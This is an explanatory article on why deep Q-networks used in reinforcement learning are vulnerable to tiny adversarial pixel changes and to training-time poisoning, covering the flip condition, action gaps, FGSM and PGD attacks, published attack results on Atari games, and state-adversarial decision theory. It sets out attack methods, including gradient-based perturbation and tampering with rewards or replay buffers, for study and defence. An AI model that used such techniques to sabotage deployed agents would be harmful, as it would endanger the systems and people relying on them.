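# Why Deep Q-Networks Are Fragile to Small Input Changes and to Poisoned Training

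## How a deep Q-network turns an observation into an action

Deep Q-learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards, without anyone labelling the right answer for each situation. A neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN, takes in what the agent observes and outputs one number for each available action, an estimate of the reward that will follow. The agent then takes the action with the highest number. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2013) introduced the design and tested it on seven Atari 2600 games. With the same architecture and settings for every game, the DQN beat earlier learning programs on six of them and an expert human player on three.

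An attacker can change the action a DQN chooses by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who interferes during training can leave the agent playing badly long afterwards.

DQNs are still used, mostly for problems with a small number of distinct actions. Of the 115 papers covered in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025), 22 use a DQN. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) treats the DQN and its extensions as standard tools in a field that includes particle accelerator control. In *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, Lillo (2026) trained a later variant of the DQN to quote buying and selling prices in a simulated market. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Real-Time Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2026) describes a much smaller network, intended to run on an ordinary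 device near the charging stations.

### Rewards, policies and Q-values

In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. The *state* is the complete condition of the game at one moment, stored in the emulator's memory. The *observation* is what the agent receives, in this case the picture on the screen. Many formulas use *s* for both, which causes no problem unless someone alters the picture without changing the game.

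At each step the agent picks an *action* (up, down or stay) and receives a *reward* of 1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each observation. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

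The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. True Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over any randomness. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

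An agent does not know the true values at the start. Q-learning begins with guesses and corrects them from experience. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the correction in its usual form:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) )

The last bracket is the *Bellman target*, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Suppose the estimate for "up" is 0.50, the step gives no reward, and the highest Q-value in the next state is 0.80. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.792. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.792, or about 0.529. Over many updates, the value of a winning shot spreads backwards to the moves that set it up.

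The target includes the agent's own estimate of the value at s′. If that estimate is wrong, the error passes into the value at s, and later into the values of the states before s.

### From four frames to one choice

For a small problem, the estimates fit in a table with one entry for each state and action. Atari games have far too many possible screens for this, and a table has no useful estimate for a screen that never came up in training. A DQN replaces the table with a neural network, which uses the same adjustable weights to compute estimates for every input.

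The Atari console produces colour images of 210 by 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each image to grey, shrank it and cropped it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so they stacked the last four. The network's input is therefore 28,224 numbers, which pass through these stages:

| Stage | What it does | Size of result |
|---|---|---|
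| Input | Four grey frames | 84 × 84 × 4 |
| First convolutional layer | 16 filters, each 8 × 8 pixels, moving 4 pixels at a time | 20 × 20 × 16 |
| Second convolutional layer | 32 filters, each 4 × 4, moving 2 positions at a time | 9 × 9 × 32 |
| Fully connected layer | Combines all the results so far | 256 |
| Output layer | One Q-value per action | 4 to 18, depending on the game |

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and gives a large result wherever the pixels match its pattern. The network learns these patterns during training. Some earlier networks took the action as an input alongside the screen and needed a separate run for each action. Mnih and colleagues gave each action its own output, so a single run produces all the Q-values.

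The agent then compares the Q-values and takes the *greedy action*, the one with the highest value, however small its lead. The difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values is the *action gap*. In one trained Pong agent, all the Q-values were near 0.7 while the ball was far away, because the agent had time to recover from any move. As the ball came close, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9.

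A single network both interprets the pixels and estimates the Q-values. Many older systems worked from features that engineers had chosen, such as the positions of objects. Mnih and colleagues gave their network no such features and no information about the particular game. The network has no separate record of where the ball and paddle are that a programmer could check for plausibility, and a change in the pixels feeds directly into the estimates of reward.

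The shared weights also let a DQN handle screens it has never seen. *Adaptive hybrid coupling with operator inference, the overlapping Schwarz alternating method* (2026), which applies a DQN to scientific simulation, explains that the learned function varies smoothly from state to state and so gives reasonable values for unseen states. This generally holds for ordinary inputs, but it can fail badly for inputs chosen to mislead the network.

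### How the network learns

Training alternates between playing and correcting. In the 2013 system each step went as follows:

1. The agent takes a random action with a probability called the *exploration rate*, and otherwise the greedy action. The rate fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, so early play was pure trial and error.
2. The agent stores the *transition*, meaning the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation, in a *replay buffer* that held the most recent million frames.
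3. The training program draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a Bellman target for each.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the squared difference between each target and the network's current Q-value.

Drawing transitions at random from the buffer reduces a problem that arises when an agent learns from its own play. Successive frames are nearly identical, and the agent's current preferences determine which frames come next. If "left" looks best, the agent goes left and gathers mostly left-hand data. If the preference then switches, the data switch too, and the weights can swing back and forth or diverge. Mixing old and new transitions dampens these swings and also lets the program learn from each transition many times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely with replay switched off.

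Training is also unstable because the target comes from the same weights the program is adjusting, so each correction moves the target too. The 2015 version of the DQN, which extended the tests to 49 games, added a *target network*, a copy of the DQN that supplies the Bellman targets and stays fixed until the next copy replaces it. Current work still uses both devices, at various scales. The 2026 charging controller has only 13 input numbers and 4 actions, with a buffer of 10,000 transitions and a fresh target network every 100 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues, like the simulation work above, use a variant called Double DQN, in which the main network picks the best next action and the target network scores it. This reduces a tendency to overestimate action values.

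Exploration usually stops when training ends. After that, the observation alone determines the action, so anyone with a copy of the weights can compute in advance what the agent will do on any screen.

### Where an adversary can reach

An attacker can tamper with this loop at three points: the observation, the reward and the stored transition. In the worked example, if an attacker changes the reward from 0 to −1, the target drops from 0.792 to −0.208 and the estimate for "up" falls to about 0.429 instead of rising to 0.529. If the attacker instead alters the next observation so that its highest Q-value is 0.20, the target is 0.198 and the estimate falls to about 0.470, even though the reward is unchanged. An attacker with access to the replay buffer can make either change directly in a stored transition, which the training program may then sample repeatedly until newer data overwrite it.

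The attacks fall into two kinds, depending on when they happen. A *test-time attack* alters the observations of a trained agent. It does not change the weights, and the network receives true observations again once the attacker stops. *Poisoning* alters observations, rewards or stored data during training. This affects the weights the agent learns, so the effects can continue after the attacker stops.

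Most work on test-time attacks uses a model called the *state-adversarial decision process*. The attacker replaces the true observation with a false one, but the environment continues from its true state and gives the true reward. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that any loss under attack therefore comes from the agent choosing a poor action. In Pong, for example, the ball moves as before, but the agent moves the paddle to the wrong place.

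Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the network's weights, while a *black-box* attacker does not and usually trains a substitute network, then computes a perturbation on it that may also work on the target. A perturbation that works on both networks is said to *transfer*. A black-box attacker may still know a lot about the target. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the black-box attacker can use the victim's training environment. In one version, the attacker also knows the architecture and training method and lacks only the random starting weights. In a harder version, the attacker does not know the training method either.

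Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, describe a black-box poisoner who can change a game's pixels but not its score. The attacker does not know the network's architecture or weights, but does know the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the target network updates. The attacker must change each frame before the agent reads it, by predicting the frame, working faster than the agent samples the screen or delaying delivery. For physical systems, Behzadan and Munir suggest moving objects or lighting parts of the scene with a laser pointer, though their experiment used only a simulated game of Pong.

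### How small a small change is

The standard measure of the size of an attack is the *perturbation radius*, written ε, which is the most the attacker may raise or lower any single input value. Pixels are scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white, and the attacker may change all 28,224 values at once.

An ordinary greyscale image file stores each pixel in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels from 0 to 255. One level is therefore 1/255 of the scale, about 0.0039. An attacker with ε = 1/255 can make each pixel at most one level lighter or darker.

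Huang and colleagues found that a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one shade, was in many cases enough to cut a trained agent's score by half or more. Converting the altered images back to 8 bits made them indistinguishable from the originals. An attacker therefore could not deliver such a change through an 8-bit camera feed or image file, and would have to alter the numbers after the software has converted them for the network. A change of 1/255 or more can survive in an ordinary digital image.

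The radius limits the change to each pixel, so it does not cover every kind of disturbance. Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. Over the whole input, a radius of 0.001 adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. For a given total, this concentrated attack did the most damage. In Pong, it added a false ball below the real one, and the paddle missed. A person might well notice such a change, but not one spread evenly over the input.

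### From image classifiers to Q-networks

Researchers first found the weakness in networks that label pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image it had got right, and called the altered images *adversarial examples*. For 64 photographs, the average change was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two shades of grey. In the examples they published, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

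Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Changes computed on one digit classifier also fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Szegedy and colleagues' search for these changes was slow, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a quick method based on the network's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. Later networks have the same problem, and the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states its finding.

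A DQN reads images through the same kind of convolutional layers as an image classifier, so an obvious question was whether it shared the classifier's weakness to small input changes. The answer was less obvious because a classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, whereas each reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data. Huang and colleagues thought that two agents trained on the same game might differ enough that an attack designed for one would fail on the other.

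In January 2017, Behzadan and Munir attacked a DQN while it was still learning Pong. In February, Huang and colleagues attacked trained agents on four Atari games, comparing DQN with two methods that train a policy directly. All three methods produced vulnerable agents, and perturbations made for one agent also worked on others, including those trained by a different method, though less effectively. The DQN agents tended to be the most susceptible, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The study used at most three agents per game and method and averaged each result over ten episodes, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that all three are vulnerable.

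## Why a small change in the input can change the chosen action

A DQN takes the action with the highest Q-value, so an attacker can change the action without causing a large error in the Q-values. The perturbation only has to raise another action's Q-value above that of the original choice, which happens when it shifts the difference between the two values by more than the original gap.

### The flip condition

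Let x be an observation consisting of n numbers, let a be the greedy action and let b be one of the others. The lead of a over b is

D(x) = Q(x, a) − Q(x, b)

If b is the second-best action, D(x) is the action gap. The gradient of D contains one number per input. The number for input i, written gᵢ, is the rate at which the lead grows as that input increases. If the attacker adds a small amount dᵢ to each input, the new lead is approximately

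D(x + d) ≈ D(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

The attacker wants the added terms to be as negative as possible and can change each input by at most ε. Each term depends on one input only, so the attacker can handle the inputs separately, lowering an input by ε where gᵢ is positive and raising it by ε where gᵢ is negative. Every input then takes ε|gᵢ| off the lead, and the greedy action changes if

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) > D(x)

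This is the *flip condition*. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the same expression for image classifiers, with the classifier's loss in place of a difference between Q-values.

With more than two actions, the attacker can check the condition for each alternative to the greedy action. The second-best action has the smallest Q-value gap to close, but a lower-ranked action may be easier to move to the top if its gradients are steeper.

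Suppose a network has the 28,224 inputs of the Atari DQN, the action gap is 0.05, and the gradients of that gap with respect to the inputs average 0.0005 in absolute value. Changing one pixel by a single shade, 1/255, changes the gap by about 0.000002. Changing every pixel by one shade in the right direction reduces it by 28,224 × 0.0005 × 1/255, or about 0.055, which is enough to change the action. The smallest change per pixel that would do this is about 0.0035, slightly less than one shade.

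Now suppose every pixel changes by the same amount, but up or down at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 28,224 is 168, so if all the gradients are the same size, the lead typically moves by 168 × 0.0005 × 1/255, or about 0.0003, which is less than 1% of the gap. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw in digit classifiers, which tolerated random noise far stronger than the adversarial changes that fooled them.

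*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that even a purely linear model is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, because the attacker's total effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the effect grows with √n instead of n, because standard practice gives a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, in proportion to 1/√n. They proved this for common architectures before training and found in experiments on image classifiers that the pattern persisted after training. By this rule, a network that reads four stacked frames would be about twice as vulnerable as one that reads a single frame.

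An observation is easy to attack when the gap between the Q-values is small compared with the gradients of their difference. Doubling every Q-value doubles both the gap and these gradients, so the agent remains exactly as vulnerable as before. Its vulnerability also stays the same if 100 is added to every Q-value, since this changes neither quantity.

### Why action gaps are often small

The Q-value of a wrong action is the return expected if the agent makes that mistake once and plays well from then on. In most frames of a game, one mistake is easy to undo. Suppose a Pong agent expects to win a point whose discounted value is 0.70. A wrong move delays the point by two steps, one to go the wrong way and one to come back. With γ at 0.99, the value falls to 0.70 × 0.99², or about 0.686, so the action gap is only 0.014. If the ball is so far away that the wrong move causes no delay, the gap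 is zero.

Frequent decisions shrink the gap between action values further. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) notes that each action in an Atari game has little effect. A frame lasts one-sixtieth of a second, and agents usually choose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that the Q-values of different actions in a state get closer together as the time between decisions shrinks. During a time step of length δt, the agent collects a reward proportional to δt, and its action moves the state by a distance proportional to δt. If value varies smoothly across states, the next state's value also differs from the current one's by an amount proportional to δt. Halving the time step therefore roughly halves the gap between the actions' Q-values,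 and in the limit of continuous time the gap disappears. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and smooth values, so it does not cover abrupt events such as a ball reaching or missing a paddle.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that a Double DQN trained on Seaquest had an average action gap of about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. The gap was therefore roughly 0.3% of the state value. This ratio matters for learning because small training errors can reorder the actions. It matters less for whether an input change flips the chosen action, because that depends on the differences between Q-values, and any amount they share cancels out.

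### What research on action gaps supports

An agent can still play well when the gaps between its actions' Q-values are small. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, studied problems with two actions and showed that the greedy action is correct when the error in each Q-value is less than half the gap. With a gap of 0.05, the greedy action is correct if the errors are below 0.025. If the gap is tiny, the agent may choose the wrong action but loses little performance. Farahmand proved that when small gaps are rare, the loss in performance falls faster than the error in the Q-values. In a simulated chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the error after k rounds of learning shrank roughly like 0.95^k, and the loss like 0.95^(1.85k).

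This explains how an agent with inaccurate Q-values can play well. It is not evidence that DQNs have small gaps, and small gaps were rare in Farahmand's chain. It also doesn't show that an agent under attack will play well. A perturbation acts like an error in the Q-values, but the attacker chooses the perturbation for each observation and can make the error exceed half of a large gap. An attacker can also cause a mistake at every step, and many mistakes in a row may lose far more reward than one would expect from the gaps.

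Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the danger of small gaps between Q-values with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating brings an immediate reward and a 50% chance of entering a permanently bad state. Abstaining has only a slightly higher Q-value, because the Q-value of eating is calculated as if the agent eats once and then always abstains. An estimation error no larger than this gap can make the agent keep eating, which is the worst available policy.

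Their remedy changes the training target. One version, *advantage learning*, takes the gap between an action's Q-value and the best one, and subtracts a fraction of that gap from the action's target. This lowers the Q-values of inferior actions further. In tests on 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN on 37 and significantly worse on one. On a recorded episode of Space Invaders, it also produced much larger action gaps.

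Bellemare and colleagues studied errors that arise during learning and did not test altered observations. Wider gaps would protect against an attacker only if the gradients of the Q-value differences grew less than the gaps did, and Bellemare and colleagues did not measure those gradients. Gap size does not fully explain learning problems either. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether small gaps explain why agents learn poorly with low discount factors. Neither the absolute size of the gap nor its size relative to the Q-values accounted for the problem, and the paper instead proposed that the cause was variation in gap size from state to state.

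Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found evidence in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that many DQN choices depend on small leads in estimated value. They compared the greedy actions for batches of stored observations from 15 Atari games before and after a single weight update. In a typical DQN run, the greedy action changed in about 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, the rate was still about 5% per update.

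Schaul and colleagues also looked for the cause of this *policy churn*. Churn was lower when the gaps between action values were wider. Advantage learning reduced it substantially, and replacing the deep network with a linear function reduced it dramatically. Their main hypothesis is that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every weight change can affect all states, and that small gaps make it easier for these updates to change which action has the highest value.

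Churn is only indirect evidence about attacks, because it results from changes to the weights, while a test-time attacker changes only the observation. It still implies that an ordinary training step can change the agent's chosen action in a sizeable share of states. Most of these changes seem harmless, since Schaul and colleagues found that churn continued in Pong agents that were already playing about as well as possible. An attacker who wants to lower the score therefore has to change the choices that affect it.

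Researchers disagree about whether larger action gaps are desirable during training. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the work on churn as an implicit challenge to Bellemare and colleagues, because frequent changes of action help an agent explore. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats churn as a probable source of instability and proposes a method to reduce it. The results of Schaul and colleagues are compatible with both views. Their agents trained well with advantage learning even when the exploration rate was zero, so wider gaps had not removed all the useful variation. After training, the agent no longer explores, so small gaps no longer help it do so.

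### Turning the condition into an attack

A white-box attacker can compute the gradient with respect to every pixel in one backward pass through the network, using the same procedure that training uses to compute gradients for the weights. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced for classifiers, then makes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

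Here J is a loss that rises as the network's preference for its original choice weakens, and ∇J is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive, negative or zero, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full radius.

Applying this to a DQN raises a difficulty. The agent's output is a choice of action, and the choice stays the same until the moment it flips. A loss based on the choice itself is therefore flat almost everywhere, with a gradient of zero, and the attacker learns nothing about which way to move. Huang and colleagues solved this by passing the Q-values through a *softmax*, a function that turns them into probabilities:

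p(b) = exp(Q(x, b) / T) / Σ exp(Q(x, c) / T)

The sum runs over all actions c, and T is a setting called the temperature, which Huang and colleagues fixed at 1. Unlike the choice, these probabilities change smoothly with the pixels. If a is the original greedy action, the loss is J = −log p(a), and differentiating it gives

∇J = (1/T) · Σ p(b) · ∇[ Q(x, b) − Q(x, a) ]

Each term in this sum points in the direction that most quickly reduces the lead of a over one rival. With only two actions, FGSM therefore produces exactly the perturbation used to derive the flip condition. With more actions, it follows a weighted average of the directions for all the rivals. When the temperature is 1 and the gaps between Q-values are small, the weights are nearly equal. For example, two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.05 receive probabilities of about 51% and 49%. FGSM then pushes towards all the rivals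 at once and can miss the one that could most easily overtake a.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) shows that as the softmax temperature falls, the loss at an altered observation approaches a multiple of the difference between the highest Q-value there and the Q-value of the original action. An attacker could also skip the softmax and differentiate a Q-value difference directly. The softmax is used only to compute the attack, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

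*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size, h:

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + h · sign(∇J(x(t))) )

After each step, the attacker clips every pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attacker change direction if the earlier one stops helping. Ten steps take about ten times as much computation as FGSM.

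Attackers often start PGD from a random point within the allowed radius. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes runs from 100,000 random starting points for each example. It suggests, based on experiments with classifiers rather than a proof, that a network able to withstand PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) says that PGD has become the standard test of defences and is much more effective than FGSM, particularly against networks trained to resist attack.

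### What the attacks do to trained agents

Huang and colleagues attacked their agents with FGSM because it takes little computation. They compared DQN with TRPO and A3C on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and method, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and tested only those that scored within 80% of the best. All the agents had the same network architecture.

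In the worked example, the radius of 0.001 that often halved returns in Huang and colleagues' experiment would shrink the gap of 0.05 by only 0.014, too little to change the chosen action. The agents in the experiment must therefore have had steeper gradients, smaller gaps at the decisions that mattered, or both. Huang and colleagues reported returns but did not measure gradients or gaps.

The DQN agents were more susceptible than the TRPO and A3C agents, most clearly when the attacker spread the change evenly over the pixels. Since the architecture was the same, the difference must come from the training method or the way the agent selects actions. A DQN switches completely to another action as soon as that action's Q-value is the highest. TRPO and A3C produce a probability for each action, so a slight change in the network's output changes their behaviour only slightly. The way the agents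 select actions may explain part of the difference, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of training.

The linear approximation may also explain why the attack that concentrated its changes in a few pixels did the most damage. A given total change has a larger predicted effect when the attacker concentrates it on the pixels with the largest absolute gradients than when the attacker spreads it evenly, because the effect of an even spread depends on the average absolute gradient. However, turning a pixel from black to white is a large change, so the approximation predicts the exact effect poorly.

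Later experiments with stronger attacks found a complete collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, tested vanilla DQNs on four Atari games at a radius of 1/255. They used PGD with ten steps and another attack, MinBest, which also minimises the probability of the action the agent would otherwise take. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes:

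| Game | Clean return | Return under PGD | Return under MinBest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BankHeist | 1,317.2 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| RoadRunner | 41,492 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, an agent scores 21 if it wins every point and −21 if it loses every point. An attacker could cause this reversal without changing any pixel by more than one shade. The scores of a second set of ordinary DQNs, which Li and colleagues trained for a separate comparison, also collapsed in all four games. Agents trained with defences still scored 21 in Pong under the same attacks, so the altered images still contained the information an agent needs to play.

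These networks read single frames, so they had 7,056 inputs instead of 28,224. By the linear estimate, an attack at this radius would need an average absolute gradient of about 0.0018 to overturn a gap of 0.05, more than three times the figure in the worked example. We cannot tell from the returns how large the gaps were or which decisions the attacks changed. In Pong, the attacker might overcome a large gap just as the ball arrives, or reverse many earlier decisions with small gaps until the paddle is too far away to recover.

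DQNs with fewer inputs can be much harder to disrupt. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested DQNs on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using 8 input numbers, and on Highway, a driving task with 25. It applied FGSM and PGD at radii from 0 to 0.05 and averaged the return over that range. With no defence, the LunarLander agent kept 79% of its clean return under FGSM and 85% under PGD, while the Highway agent kept 97% and 99%. These averages include radius 0 and other small radii, so the loss at the largest radius may be greater.

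The contrast with Atari fits the flip condition, since these observations have few inputs. But the number of inputs does not fully explain the contrast, because Highway has three times as many inputs as LunarLander and its agent lost less. The tasks also differ in their gaps, their gradients and how much a wrong action reduces the reward. The inputs are also physical quantities such as position and speed, so a radius of 0.05 is not comparable to the same radius for pixels.

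The single-step attack, FGSM, surprisingly did more damage than PGD in Mohan and colleagues' tests. They suggest that one step was already enough to cross the sensitive boundaries between actions. The settings may also have contributed, because their PGD takes ten steps of one-tenth of the radius each. When PGD starts from the original observation, an input reaches the full radius only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, whereas FGSM moves every input with a nonzero gradient by the full radius at once.

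### Where the linear account stops being sufficient

The flip condition uses the gradient at the original observation, but the gradient can change as the pixels do. With two actions, PGD would have no advantage over FGSM if the gradient were the same throughout the allowed region. Huang and colleagues say FGSM works because deep networks often behave linearly over surprisingly large regions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term accounted for most of the damage in their experiments, although they note that other terms could dominate for perturbations of finite size. Those experiments used image classifiers, so they do not show how well the linear approximation works for a particular DQN.

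A stricter condition can rule out a change of action. Let L be the largest sum of absolute gradients anywhere within the radius. No permitted perturbation can reduce the lead by more than εL, so the chosen action cannot change if εL is smaller than the lead over every rival action. L is hard to compute exactly for a deep network. The sum at the original observation may be much smaller than L, so a network can pass the simple test and still be vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite defences that hid or distorted classifiers' gradients and seemed effective until attackers found usable approximations to those gradients.

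The linear account also does not explain why training leaves the gradients so large compared with the gaps. Even for classifiers, researchers have disagreed about the cause. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time, but proposes that the cause is how the boundary between classes tilts relative to the data. For a DQN, the training objective is another possible cause, since it rewards low average error on the observations the agent collects and does little to directly constrain the network's outputs on altered observations nearby.

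## Why an exact value function can also fail when observations are falsified

An attacker can make an agent play badly even if the agent has learned the true Q-value of every action in every state. If the attacker reports the wrong state, the agent looks up the correct values for that state and takes the action that is best there, which may be a bad action in the state it is actually in.

Suppose an agent is in the top row of a grid, one sideways move from a piece of gold. An attacker falsely reports that the agent is in the cell below. From that cell the gold would be two moves away, and going up first would be as good as going sideways first. If the agent goes up, it hits the wall and stays where it is. If it always chooses up, the attacker can repeat the same report forever and the agent will never reach the gold, even though every Q-value is correct.

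The flip condition describes a different problem. In the Atari attacks, the altered image still showed the same game position, but the network's Q-values for it were wrong, so a better network could have chosen a good action. On the grid, the false report removes information the agent needs, and more accurate Q-values cannot restore it.

### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial decision process to study this problem. It has the states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary decision process, plus a set B(s) of every observation the attacker may show when the true state is s. For images, B(s) usually contains every image within ε of the true one. The attacker picks an observation o from B(s),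 the agent chooses an action a based on o alone, and the environment responds to a in the true state s.

The attacker follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. Most attacks on trained networks work this way because the weights no longer change.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this model with the *robust decision process*, in which the environment's transition probabilities take their worst values. In that process, the agent sees the true state, but the environment may behave differently from what the agent learned, as when a robot is heavier than its simulated version.

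Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary decision process. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's value under the strongest attack satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σ π(a | o) · E[ r + γ · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over actions and π(a | o) is the probability that the agent takes action a on seeing o. Zhang and colleagues prove that a strongest attacker exists and does not need to randomise. It also follows that an attacker can use reinforcement learning to find a good attack, for example by training one DQN to mislead another. FGSM and PGD consider only the current decision. A trained attacker can let a harmless action pass now if that leads to a costlier mistake later.

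### Why no policy may be best from every state

The agent's problem is harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example of three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving in S1 or staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 100. The attacker may report any state as any other.

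With true observations, the best policy is to leave S1 and then stay put, which earns 100 from any start. The attacker can defeat this policy by reporting S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3. The agent then always takes the wrong action and earns nothing. These are the values of several policies under the strongest attack:

| Policy | Starting in S1 | Starting in S2 | Starting in S3 |
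|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for true observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 61 | 66 | 63 |

Only the top policy uses the observation, so the attacker cannot influence the others. To earn 100 from S2, the agent must stay whatever it sees, because the attacker can show it anything. But an agent that always stays earns nothing from S1, where a policy that randomises earns 50 or more. So no policy is best from every starting state. Randomising can also help here, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that does not randomise. A particular starting state can still have a best policy, and from S2 it is to always stay.

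The best policy also depends on the attack. Against the attacker who swaps the reports, an agent can earn 100 by staying when it sees S1 and moving when it sees S2. If the attacker stops, the same agent gets stuck in S1 and earns nothing. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, conjecture that in general no fixed policy is optimal against all types of attack. This is certainly true in the three-state example, because to earn 100 from every start, an agent that sees S1 must move if there is no attacker and stay if there is one.

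Zhang and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the agent's action probabilities. The constant is 2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest reward, or about 19,800 in the example, where no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can shift the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. A DQN switches completely from one action to another, so the bound is uninformative if the attacker can change the action in even one state. The result is more useful as a reason to train agents whose actions change little when observations are perturbed.

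### When the best action stays the same

The attacker in the three-state example can report any state, but an attacker who can change each pixel by only one shade is much more restricted. Li and colleagues argue that in this case an optimal robust policy usually exists, meaning one that does best from every state when each policy faces its own strongest attack. They assume that every state within ε of the true state has the same best action as the true state, according to the true Q-values.

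Under this assumption, an agent with exact Q-values takes the same action whichever permitted observation it receives, so its return under attack equals its clean return. No other policy can do better under attack, because an attack never raises a return above the best possible clean one. The ordinary optimal policy is therefore also the optimal robust policy. A trained DQN would then fail only because its Q-values are wrong, and Li and colleagues attribute this to training that reduces the average Bellman error instead of the worst-case error.

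Their evidence includes pairs of original and altered frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the same action is best. They also trained agents with their own defence on four games, and returns with and without a PGD attack stayed close throughout training. One finished agent scored 1,349.6 on BankHeist without an attack and 1,347.6 under PGD. The gap was sometimes larger, as when a version that used PGD in training fell from 49,700 to 43,286 on RoadRunner.

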